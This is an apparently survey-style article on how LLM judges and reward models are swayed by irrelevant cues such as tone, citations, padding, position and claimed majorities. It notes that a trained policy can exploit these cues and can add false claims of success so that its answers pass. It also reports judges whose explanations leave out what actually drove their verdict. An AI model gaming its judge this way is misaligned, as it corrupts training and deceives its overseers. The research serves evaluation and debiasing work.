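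The implicit reward models did much worse when the wording changed. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained judges to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement. Preferred answers included "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected ones included "Considering the statement, I say no". They then tested the judges on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Scalar heads and Yes/No judges ranked all of these correctly. Implicit reward models got about 2% right, far below chance, so training had taught them to prefer disagreement in the new wordings.

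The reason lies in what a training step changes. Suppose that only the final layer learns and the hidden states stay fixed. For a scalar head, one step on a pair of answers changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h_new·(h_preferred − h_rejected)

The new answer's score rises if its hidden state resembles the preferred answer's, whatever words it uses. The formula for a Yes/No judge has extra coefficients but also depends mainly on how similar the hidden states are. In an implicit reward model, the specific words matter. Training on "yes" makes "yes" more likely, and because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, synonyms such as "certainly" can become less likely.

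Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token answers. Training does not change the weights of a token that is missing from the training answers, so two such tokens keep equal scores, and the judge can choose between them no better than chance.

Relying on words isn't always a disadvantage. After training on chat, the implicit reward models were ten points more accurate than the other two kinds on maths and code, though the paper doesn't establish why. These figures all measure accuracy on new answers, not the effect of padding or tone, so they are evidence that Yes/No judges resemble scalar heads, but not that the two share the same biases.

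### Typed decision models and the names of their options

Typed decision models are the commercial version of this format. A request contains the material to judge, a question and a list of options, each with a name and usually a definition. The model computes one score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities over that list alone. With two options this gives

P(A) = σ(z_A − z_B)

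so the gap between two scores again decides everything. The company TypeSafe introduced the best-known of these models, Jev, in September 2026. Most others are ordinary language models that developers have fine-tuned for the purpose. One of them, Tev1, keeps the language model's normal final layer and answers with a single letter, while Perplexity Decider has a new decision layer in its place.

Such a model cannot return an option outside the list, and TypeSafe advertises an error rate of 0% in this sense. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested whether the models choose options for the right reason. They took 1,200 yes/no questions about matters such as invoices and security alerts, in which "yes" might stand for "A human should inspect this run." They then swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" and stated the new definitions in the request. A model that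 follows the definitions should now give the opposite answer to express the same decision.

Swapping the option names "yes" and "no" changed 76.9% of the decisions made by Laya, a small open model, and 32.5% of Jev's. Swapping the neutral names 0 and 1 changed only 6.5% and 2.1%, respectively. Jev isn't fully deterministic, but repeating an identical request changed at most 1.3% of its decisions. Random strings such as "xg6a6" had about as little effect as neutral names, so the problem comes from what "yes" and "no" ordinarily mean.

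For Laya, the swap also reversed the ranking. A randomly chosen positive case scored higher than a negative one 93.8% of the time before the swap, but only 23.2% afterwards. Changing the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking. If this score were the reward, training would push the policy in the wrong direction.

Developers of a judge are more likely to narrow the meaning of "yes" than to reverse it. For example, they might reserve "yes" for answers that are correct and also show their working. A model that goes by the word instead of its definition might then accept a correct answer without any working. Sun and colleagues tested only complete reversals, so the size of the effect for narrowed definitions is unknown.

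They recommend neutral names, with all the meaning in the definitions. On the yes/no questions, replacing yes/no with 0/1 lowered Laya's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both classes, only from 87.2% to 83.7%. On questions with three to sixteen options, however, replacing the names with letters cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Laya apparently got much of its information from the names, so a developer should check accuracy before removing them.

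### Twelve tests on fifteen judges

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran the broadest test of irrelevant cues on judges of this kind. They gave the same prompts to eight typed decision models and seven written-verdict judges. The prompts and most of the cues came from an earlier benchmark called CALM. Two of the written-verdict judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, date from the time of CALM. The other five date from 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol.

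Each prompt shows a question and two answers and asks which is better. In each of 533 pairs about maths and science, GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers, which reach the right result, but one is less clear and coherent. The other 439 pairs come from public preference data and cover subjects from code to role play. The researchers made 13,251 altered prompts by changing one thing at a time. They also sent every original prompt twice.

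The repetition matters because some judges change their verdict when nothing has changed. The main measure, the excess, subtracts these changes:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

If a judge changes 26 of 100 verdicts after a cue and 10 of 100 on a plain repetition, the excess is 16 in 100. This slightly understates the cue's effect, because chance sometimes changes a verdict back. If the cue changes a verdict with probability q and chance independently does so with probability r, the excess is q(1 − 2r). In the example, r is 0.10 and the excess is 0.16, so the cue's true effect, q, is 0.20, or 20 in 100. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased in a test if the whole 95% interval of its excess lies above 5 in 100.

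The table gives the lowest and highest excess in each group, per 100 verdicts. For broken reasoning, where the verdict should change, it shows how many flaws a judge missed.

| Cue | Typed models | Biased, of 8 | Written judges of 2026 | Biased, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 24 to 39 | 8 | 29 to 38 | 5 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 8 to 38 | 7 | 26 to 35 | 5 |
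| Invented citation on the worse answer | 8 to 18 | 7 | 9 to 32 | 3 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 3 to 27 | 5 | 1 to 6 | 0 |
| Swapped positions | 8 to 24 | 8 | 1 to 6 | 0 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 2 to 21 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 0 |
| Padding on the better answer | 2 to 14 | 3 | 10 to 19 | 5 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Broken reasoning overlooked | 1 to 12 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 |
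| Note about an assistant's favourite food | 1 to 6 | 0 | 1 to 7 | 1 |
| Note about an assistant's identity | 2 to 9 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 2 to 5 | 0 | −1 to 2 | 0 |

Averaged over all twelve tests, the median typed model had an excess of 11.5 and the median written judge of 2026 had 9.7. This difference is small, but the two kinds of judge differ much more on individual cues.

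**Emotional tone** had the largest effect. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its conclusion. The typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was rewritten but stayed near 100% when the worse one was, so these judges penalise emotion. The written judges of 2026 reacted at least as strongly, with accuracy falling from 97% to 30%.

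Part of this drop may reflect sound judgment. Both answers in these pairs are correct and differ mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can damage. Many people would also mark down the angry rewrite that opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" No human readers rated the rewrites, so nobody knows how much of the effect is bias. Zhou and colleagues' smaller figures for scalar judges aren't a fair comparison, because their test strengthened the emotion in the worse answer, where a penalty can't make a correct verdict wrong.

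**Citations** also lowered an answer's chances. The median typed model's accuracy was 66% before the researchers added an invented source. It fell to 41% with the source on the better answer and rose to 81% with the source on the worse one. The rise doesn't make the citation useful, since the judge penalized the cited answer in both cases. Again, the reaction may be partly justified, because one of the invented sources has Nelson Mandela commenting on a quiz question about birds leaving the nest. A test with real citations would show whether the judges penalize sources in general or only implausible ones.

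**Padding** is the clearest case in which the typed models did better. When the better answer was padded, their median accuracy fell from 99% to 94%, while that of the 2026 written judges fell from 97% to 85%. All five written judges were biased in this test, compared with three of the eight typed models (Jev, Kev and D1). Padding raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 95%. Newer judges in both formats therefore tend to penalise padding that an older one rewarded. The newer scalar judges behaved similarly on padded arithmetic.

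**Position** affected every typed model, although the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. The excess ranged from 8 for Jev and Perplexity Decider to 24 for Tev1. It was at most 6 for the written judges of 2026, but 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, so writing an explanation didn't protect those older judges. The direction of the effect varied, as five of the typed models gave the second place a higher probability and three didn't.

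**Claimed majorities** appeared in a sentence after the two answers, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question." The typed models' excess ranged from 3 for Solar Decide to 27 for Clef. All eight changed more verdicts when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%.

Some tests had little effect. Notes about an assistant's race, religion or health changed about as many verdicts as a note calling it a software engineer, so the changes came from the extra sentence rather than the trait it mentioned. Nearly all the judges detected broken reasoning, but the paper's printed example contains an obvious error, pricing a magazine by counting unicorn horns, so it doesn't establish that a typed model can find a subtle one. In an earlier study that Lukassen and colleagues cite, Jev came within three points of GPT-6 where the verdict could be read directly from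 the text, but fell behind on maths and code. None of the twelve tests covers near-empty answers, which are a separate weakness.

The typed and written judges also tended to fail on the same prompts. On prompts where a judge of one kind changed its verdict, a judge of the other kind also did so 27% of the time, compared with 10% on the other prompts. In a statistical model that separates prompt effects from judge effects, the prompt effects for the two kinds correlated at 0.95. A written judge is therefore a less independent check on a typed one than the difference in format suggests.

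### One base model, with and without an explanation

Jev and Claude differ in more than output format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the format's effect. Two of the typed models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, started as Qwen3.8-27B, which is also one of the written judges. Comparing these two with Qwen3.8-27B is a cleaner test.

Under a claimed majority, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, compared with 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef. This excess understates the effect for a less consistent judge like Qwen, but the correction described above raises its figure only to about 7. The gap between Qwen and the other two is far too large to be noise.

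A judge can resist the claim without writing an explanation. On one prompt, Jev gave the better answer a probability of 0.93 and wrote nothing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same answer on that prompt, but its reply, which the paper prints, addressed the claim openly by noting that popularity doesn't measure accuracy.

Lukassen and colleagues warn that their design can't identify the cause. The typed models differ from Qwen in their fine-tuning, the form of the request, the missing explanation and how the verdict is read out. Any one of these differences, or a combination, could be responsible.

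The researchers' own results for other request formats suggest that the missing explanation isn't enough to produce the whole effect. The main test put the answers and the sentence about the majority in one block of text. The researchers also tried putting the question, each answer and any added sentence into separate labelled fields. With this format, Clef changed 7% of its verdicts under a claimed majority, down from 27%, although it still wrote no explanation. Perplexity Decider improved only from 26% to 20%. At least for Clef, the layout of the request accounts for much of the problem.

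The other cues don't show a similar gap. Clef and Qwen changed almost the same share of verdicts when the answers swapped places, 13.9% and 14.8% respectively. Clef's position excess is higher (14, against 6) only because Qwen also changes many verdicts when the same comparison is simply repeated. Qwen reacted more strongly than either typed model to emotional tone (35, against 29 for both) and to padding on the better answer (10, against 2 and 6). So this comparison links the typed format to one large extra weakness, but doesn't show that it makes a judge worse in general.

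Presentation affects other typed models too. Moving the unaltered text into separate fields changed 0.8% of Jev's verdicts but about 10% of Solar Decide's. Asking a separate question about each of six criteria, such as accuracy or depth, and averaging the probabilities didn't help much. The cue still changed 11.3% of verdicts, compared with 10.9% before, because it moved the probabilities for nearly all the criteria together.

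### Shifts that don't change the verdict

Counting changed verdicts misses part of a cue's effect, because a cue can change a probability without moving it across 0.5. Suppose a cue shifts the logit gap by 0.5 toward the worse answer. A judge that gave the better answer a probability of 0.60 would then give it 0.48 and change its verdict, while a judge that started at 0.90 would drop to 0.85 and keep its verdict.

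The measurements fit this picture for most cues. Pooled over all the tests except those that gave the better answer an emotional tone or a citation, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that typed models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of probability roughly halved the odds of a flip. The two excluded cues flipped confident verdicts more often. The emotional tone flipped about half of the verdicts above 0.9, and the citation flipped 14%.

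A developer can therefore send low-probability verdicts to a second judge. Outside the two exceptional tests, verdicts with a probability below 0.7 made up about a quarter of the total but three fifths of the flips. This filter would miss many of the errors that tone and citations cause.

Hidden shifts, in which the probability moves by more than 0.10 but the verdict stays the same, were about as common as flipped verdicts. The median typed model showed them on 19% to 24% of the prompts under citations, swapped positions, claimed majorities and emotional tone. These shifts aren't random variation, because sending an identical prompt again moved the probability by only 0.003 on average. The exception is Solar Decide, whose probabilities moved by about 0.10 when the same prompt was repeated.

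A change in the judge's probability that leaves the verdict the same doesn't affect a leaderboard that counts wins, but it matters when the probability is the reward. Suppose a judge compares four answers with the same reference answer and would give each a 0.70 chance of being better, but two of them contain a cue that raises this to 0.80. If the reward depends only on which answer wins, all four get the same reward, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. If the reward is the probability, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives the two answers with the cue an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The policy learns to use the cue even though no verdict has changed.

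This problem comes with an advantage described earlier. A probability breaks ties between answers that would get the same printed verdict, whether the difference reflects quality or a cue. Drawing the verdict at random according to its probability doesn't avoid the problem, since the answers with the cue would still win more often. Lukassen and colleagues tested only pairs of answers and trained no policy, so it is still unknown how far hidden shifts affect pointwise scores or real training.

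### Good calibration doesn't prevent bias

TypeSafe presents calibrated probabilities as a selling point of Jev, but the results for the eight typed models don't suggest that better-calibrated judges are harder to sway. Perplexity Decider had one of the lowest calibration errors on the preference pairs, 0.07, but a citation on the better answer affected it more than any other model, with an excess of 38. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between calibration error and average excess was weak and had opposite signs on the two sets of questions.

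One reason is that the calibration error describes the original prompts, before a cue moves the judge's confidence or its accuracy.

Calibration didn't carry over between kinds of question either. Clef had a calibration error of 0.02 on the maths and science pairs but 0.18 on the preference pairs, where it was 93% confident on average and right 75% of the time. Kev was underconfident on the maths and science pairs, where it was right 99% of the time with an average confidence of 79%. Its error there was 0.20, twice its error on the preference pairs. A threshold such as "accept above 0.8" therefore needs checking for each model and each task.

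### Asking in both orders

Position is the one bias in these tests that a developer can remove without access to the model's weights and without knowing how strong it is. Write the judge's logit gap in favour of the first answer as the sum of a part q, which depends on the answers, and a part s, which depends on the position. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of q but not of s:

gap in the original order = q + s

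gap after the swap = −q + s

Half the difference between the two gaps is q, and half their sum is s. In the pairwise version of the train example, the judge gave the long wrong answer a probability of 0.70 when it came first, and gave the short answer 0.55 when that one came first. The gaps are 0.85 and 0.20, so position (s = 0.52) contributed more than the answers did (q = 0.32). With q alone, the long answer's probability is σ(0.32) = 0.58, almost the same as the 0.575 from averaging its probabilities over the two orders.

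Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities, which had little effect on accuracy. The changes ranged from −0.2 points for Kev to +3.8 points for Tev1. Only Tev1, the model with the strongest position bias, gained clearly more than chance would explain. Position bias mostly determines the verdict in close calls, and some of those verdicts are correct by luck, so removing it makes the judge fairer but not much better at telling the answers apart.

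Typed models are cheap enough that the extra cost of averaging rarely matters. Averaging also avoids a small problem with ties. On an exact tie, Tev1, D1 and Solar Decide always return the first option, so a program that reads only the chosen option would favour whichever answer came first. Almost 3% of all requests to Tev1 ended in an exact tie.

Averaging over answer orders corrects only for cues tied to a position in the prompt. An emotional tone, a citation or a claim about what most people prefer stays with its answer when the order changes, so it still affects the average.

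## What sways a judge that explains itself in writing

A written-verdict judge may write several hundred tokens of explanation before its verdict, and it computes the verdict from that explanation as well as from the question and the answers. A cue such as bold text can therefore change which explanation the judge is likely to write. It can also change the verdict that follows a given explanation, because the judge still uses the whole prompt when it picks the verdict.

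Writing an explanation can help a judge a lot. If the question asks how long a train journey takes, a judge that works out the time itself only needs to compare its result with the two answers. But suppose its explanation begins, "The second answer correctly subtracts the departure time from the arrival time to get 175." The judge has copied this claim from the answer without checking it. Everything it writes next depends on the claim as if the judge had worked it out, because nothing in the judge's computation marks whether a sentence was checked or only repeated.

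### What the explanation leaves for the verdict to decide

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how uncertain a judge's verdict still is after the judge has written its reasoning. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, and its task was fact checking. It received a claim with a set of evidence, wrote its reasoning, and then gave one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Across 279 replies, the first token of the verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 replies the judge had picked a side although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and in none of these was "conflicting" among the 20 most likely tokens.

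The explanation already contained a conclusion, and the verdict token repeated it. For this judge, the probability of the verdict after an explanation is therefore a very poor measure of how close the decision was. It also doesn't prove that the explanation determined the verdict, because the model may have leaned towards a verdict as soon as it had read the evidence and then written an explanation to match. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to swap the explanation while keeping the evidence fixed.

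In another experiment, Xu had four judges list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling on it. When GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on a claim with conflicting evidence, it had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases. The figure was 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4. The median number of opposing items was two.

Misreading doesn't explain most of these errors in the two stronger judges. In a separate conversation, Xu asked each judge only whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. Where they had wrongly picked a side, GPT-5.6 Terra found both on 66% of claims and Claude Sonnet 5 on 62%. Where picking a side was right, the rates were 8% and 12%.

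Listing the evidence first reduced the problem for three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly picked a side on 44 of 150 claims without the list and 27 with it, while Mistral Small 4's errors rose from 32 to 37. Part of the improvement was spurious, because the judges also began to call one-sided evidence conflicting. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has independently confirmed those for the "conflicting" class. Fact checking also differs from ranking answers. Still, the two experiments together indicate that for any written judge, a conclusion stated in prose almost determines the verdict, while a flaw the judge only notes may not affect it.

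### Four designs that put words before the verdict

The simplest design is an ordinary language model prompted to explain before it decides. Because the weights don't change, a developer can compare the same model's verdicts with and without an explanation and attribute most of the difference to the explanation.

When a judge has been trained to reason, it is harder to tell how much its written reasoning contributes. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that ends in the right verdict, but it also changes the judge's weights. If the judge beats an untrained one, the extra training might explain the improvement even without the written reasoning. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 series, avoid this problem because their reasoning can be turned off, which allows the same weights to be tested with and without it.

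DeepSeek-GRM, the 2025 judge from Liu and Wang's team, writes its own principles, samples several critiques of the same answers and adds up the scores. With scores from 1 to 10, eight critiques give a total between 8 and 80, which can separate answers that a single critique would leave tied. Each score is read from its critique in the same way, so any gain from combining them has to come from differences in what the judge writes. The team also trained a scalar-head judge to rate the critiques and discard weak ones before the scores are added, which brings back the kind of scoring that written critiques were meant to improve on.

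Voting strengthens whatever most of the explanations have in common. If each explanation of the train question independently reaches the right answer 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If a cue lowers the individual rate to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Xu found a real case of this with a panel of three different models. When "conflicting" was not an available verdict, a single judge picked a side on 84.0% of the conflicting claims, and the majority did so on 88.7%. With "conflicting" available, the panel made far fewer such errors, but in 13 of the 27 errors Xu could analyse, the majority had outvoted a judge that declined to pick a side.

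Critique-out-loud reward models, which Ankner, Paul and colleagues introduced in 2024, write a critique of the answer, then use a scalar head to compute a score from the hidden state at the end of the critique. On RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgments, they were more accurate than ordinary scalar judges by about five percentage points at 8 billion parameters and six at 70 billion. Both kinds of judge had the same readout, so the gain came from the critique and the training to write it. This suggests that the advantage of judges that write comes mostly from the writing rather than the readout, but accuracy on ordinary pairs can't establish whether writing also makes a judge harder to sway.

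### The same judges with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used the switch in Qwen3 to run that comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench pairs, using the same prompts in both modes. They also changed one irrelevant detail at a time for the 4-billion-parameter model and measured how consistent its verdicts stayed.

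| Change to the comparison | Consistency, thinking off | Consistency, thinking on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer padded | 73.9% | 83.5% | 9.6 |
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% | 7.9 |
| Note about an assistant's race, gender or health | 87.8% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Claimed majority of 90% | 86.6% | 91.8% | 5.2 |
| Note about an assistant's volunteer work | 89.2% | 93.8% | 4.6 |
| Famous system named as an author | 91.2% | 93.2% | 2.0 |

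Thinking helped on every row, including the fifth, where the researchers added a sentence about feeding dogs at an animal shelter. That sentence carries no opinion about the answers, yet thinking still made the judge 4.6 points more consistent. The gains for the claimed majority and the notes about identity are barely larger. Much of the improvement on those rows may be general steadiness, since both modes sample their output at random and the researchers didn't subtract the changes that plain repetition would cause. The gains for padding and position are clearly larger than general steadiness would explain.

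The improvement also depends on the kind of question. When the answers swapped places, consistency on ordinary chat was 95.25% in both modes, but on reasoning tasks, which cover maths and code, it rose from 76% to 96% with thinking. When a famous system was named as an author, the thinking judge was slightly less consistent than the non-thinking judge on chat and hard chat, and ten points more consistent on reasoning tasks. This pattern would be expected if the text helps mainly by letting the judge recompute something.

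Accuracy followed the same pattern, rising from 77% to 96% on reasoning tasks and from 60% to 79% on hard chat, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat. The average gain across all four categories was 10.5 points, using 1.8 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt gained 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation.

There were two exceptions. On safety questions, the judge without thinking scored 95% when given a written rubric, compared with 88% for thinking, presumably because these questions depend on a policy that the judge can't work out for itself. The smallest model remained below chance on hard chat in both modes (45% and 47%), so writing more doesn't make a weak judge usable.

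### Reasoning judges and false claims

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They paired two reasoning models with related models that answer without a reasoning phase. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, and R1-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning to produce R1-70B. GPT-4o was a fifth judge. They added false statements to the prompt, such as a claim that most people believed the wrong answer or that an authority supported it.

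The table shows how much accuracy each judge lost. The false-majority figures are averages over four datasets of human preferences, and the false-authority figures over four sets of factual questions.

| Judge | Reasons first | Points lost to a false majority | Points lost to a false authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 33 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 21 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 37 | 14 |
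| R1-70B | Yes | 28 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | No | 7 | 7 |

The paper describes reasoning models as tending to be more vulnerable to a false majority, but in its own figures both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their relatives. They were still badly affected. R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on one dataset, which is worse than a coin toss. The last column does show a larger bias in a reasoning judge, as R1-70B lost 20 points to a false authority and Llama lost 14. On history questions, R1-70B fell from 61% to 29%.

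GPT-4o lost the least on both tests without any reasoning phase, so the choice of model mattered more here than whether it reasoned. The pairs also isolate the effect of reasoning less cleanly than turning it on and off in a single model would, because R1 and R1-70B received training that the models they were paired with didn't.

R1's reasoning texts show how a false claim gets into the verdict. They often began with an independent assessment, then brought up the majority's supposed view, and gradually changed the reasons for the judgment until they supported that view. On a chemistry question, a false citation led R1 to abandon a correct initial judgment. In a third test, the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the answers, and one text kept returning to "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" when the question was about where a pear was. A judge that gives no explanation could also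 be misled by such a sentence.

The study also named a new weakness, "superficial reflection bias". When the team inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, DeepSeek models chose the later answer more often. The researchers suggested that models trained to reason treat earlier text as rough work and later text as the conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reacted similarly. Even without the phrase, V3 favored the last answer more strongly than R1 did. It was on average 35 points more accurate when the better answer came last, compared with 11 points for R1. The more likely cause is something in DeepSeek's training data, a possibility the researchers also raise.

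Instructions can repair some of this damage. Warning the five judges about majorities, authorities, position and distractions raised their average accuracy under a false majority from 47% to 66% on one preference dataset, and five worked examples raised it to 74%. On chemistry questions, the same warning didn't help (50% before, 48% after), but a general instruction to look for bias in their own reasoning raised accuracy to 58%.

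Another repair, tested in Wang, Lou and colleagues' *Chain-of-Models* (2026), gives the first judge's reasoning to an auditor, a second model that makes the final judgment. Across nine models and four factual datasets, resistance to bias did not predict skill as an auditor. Kimi-K2.5 was the hardest model to sway on several biases when it judged alone, but it was poor at correcting biased reasoning by Qwen2.5-72B. A written argument for the wrong answer is itself a cue, and a judge that ignores a bare claim about an answer's popularity may still accept reasoning built on that claim.

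### Layout, lists and length

A judge can check arithmetic by recomputing it, but has no such check for layout. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) compared five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on two public benchmarks and 375 specially constructed pairs. Style produced the largest bias, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76 on a scale where zero means no preference. It mostly favoured Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04.

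The order of these two biases is almost the reverse of what early work on LLM judges emphasised. It fits the October 2026 comparison with typed decision models, in which swapping the answers barely changed the verdicts of the newest written judges. Developers have had years to notice position bias, which anyone can detect by swapping the answers and asking again. A preference for bullet points is harder to detect because people share it to some extent.

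*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from human judgments. It first looks for features that recur in cases where people and the judge disagree, which can reveal biases that nobody had listed. It then takes cases where they agree, rewrites an answer to add one of those features, and counts how often the judge changes its choice.

*GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on 1,830 cases in which a unanimous human assessment differed from the judge's. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of choices on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o changed its choice after 39.4% of the list rewrites and, in a separate test, after 36.6% of changes in length.

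Some of these reversals may be justified, since rewriting a response as a comprehensive list can add or drop content as well as change the layout. The figures also don't subtract choices that would have changed if the same test were simply repeated. One correction, which needs no retraining, estimates each feature's effect by regression and subtracts it, but it undid only about 32% of the shifts.

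Whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers depends on the model. Soumik found that Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred expanded answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers at −0.12. Word count alone doesn't explain these preferences. When one answer was a truncated version of the other, every judge recognised the complete one at least 88% of the time.

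The same length penalty would reduce Llama's bias but make Claude Sonnet 4's worse. The newest written judges in the October 2026 comparison also penalised padding, so a correction tuned on 2024 judges could now increase bias. Soumik's tests of nine debiasing strategies also suggest that a correction may not work equally well for every judge. The best combination raised agreement with the reference judgments by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

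### Confident and hedged wording

The evidence on hedged answers is thinner for written judges than for scalar ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which LLM judges marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, while human readers did not. Tapwal and colleagues also report that when summaries had identical content, confident wording and extra length could change both the judge's choice and the reasons it gave. Training a policy against such a judge would discourage it from saying "I'm not sure", even when that is the most accurate answer.

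*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how claims about the verdict affect judges that work as agents, taking several steps before ruling. The study added notes to the judge's input and varied their wording. A note asserting that a fault was present moved the verdict far more than one asking the judge to check for it, and wording a note with "definitely" moved it more than "might". Notes attributed to an expert had the largest effect and those attributed to an earlier LLM judge the smallest, although both effects were substantial. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

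On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. But claims of success still worked, and a policy can easily add them to its answer. They are also the kind it would mostly use, because it benefits when its own work passes. The note had the strongest effect in the system prompt or in a final user message, and about half as much when the researchers inserted it mid-conversation as an assistant message.

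### Explanations that omit the real reason

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could catch all these biases by reading the explanations. They showed six judges pairs of answers with a label after each one, such as "old (1950)" or "new (2025)", then swapped the labels. They measured how far the swap shifted the judges' choices and how often the judges' stated reasons mentioned the label.

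The date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 percentage points and Llama 3's by 37. On creative writing, they shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. None of the explanations in these tests mentioned the dates. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question is sometimes sensible, so the shift isn't always a fault. Leaving the dates out of the explanation is a fault, because a reader would conclude that they had played no part. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found the same thing using the same two measures.

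Mentioning the dates in their explanations didn't stop the judges from being swayed by them. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations of factual choices, yet their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they rarely or never mentioned the dates (0% and 5%), but their choices still shifted by about 30 points.

The order of the required reply limits what these results show about written-verdict judges. The model had to give its chosen answer before its reason, so the explanation could only justify a choice already made. Reasoning that comes first might influence the verdict, but it isn't a reliable account of how the model decided either. Earlier work cited by Tapwal and colleagues found models using hints to reach their answers and leaving the hints out of their step-by-step reasoning.

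Tapwal and colleagues try to make it harder for a judge to adjust its reasons to suit a preference. Their judge compares a summary by a language model with one by an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the source. It first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the source. The procedure then locks the notes, and the judge has to score each summary from them alone before ranking the two. When the researchers attached false labels of origin to the summaries, this judge's rankings and explanations changed markedly less than those of a judge that simply chose a summary and explained its choice. Locking prevents the judge from revising its evidence, but it can't help if the label has already influenced which passages the judge quotes.

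Researchers can also grade the judge's reasons. *R-Align* (2026) compares a judge's explanation with a reference explanation, extracts the fault that decides the case, and checks whether the judge identified it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does something similar for answers that cite outdated documents. The judge gets credit only if it names the document and says that a newer version has replaced it. If it complains about the content instead, the researchers count a miss, even though a tally of verdicts alone would count a success. Both methods need a known correct reason for each case, which is easier to supply for an outdated document than for a dull story.

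### Replies without a usable verdict

Unlike judges in the other formats, a judge that writes out its explanation can refuse, reach its length limit, contradict itself or fail to follow the required format. The program that reads its replies then needs a rule for what to record.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, treats a verdict as invalid if it is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, if the judge has copied the blank template "A/B/Tie", or if the reply is longer than 10,000 characters. The program never infers a verdict from free text, so if a judge writes "B" and then explains why A is better, it records B.

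Other projects count a missing verdict against the answer. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), an empty or malformed reply from the judge scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Between 252 and 505 answers scored 0 in each of four test conditions. The raw replies are unavailable, so anywhere from none to all of those zeros could be formatting failures. The study on outdated documents instead counts a missing verdict as the judge's error, recording a missed fault if the answer was bad and a false alarm if it was good.

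These choices matter little when failures are rare and random, but a great deal when the answer being judged makes a verdict less likely. Xu's main fact-checking run had only two unusable replies in 1,140 requests. In November 2026, Nagori's *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* reported a case where the answers did affect the failure rate. The study trained retrieval systems, which answer questions from documents they look up, on easily computed measures of word overlap, and several learned to copy long passages from the documents. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used automatic judge that splits an answer into claims and checks each against the documents, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from the systems that copied most, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained system's answers to the same questions.

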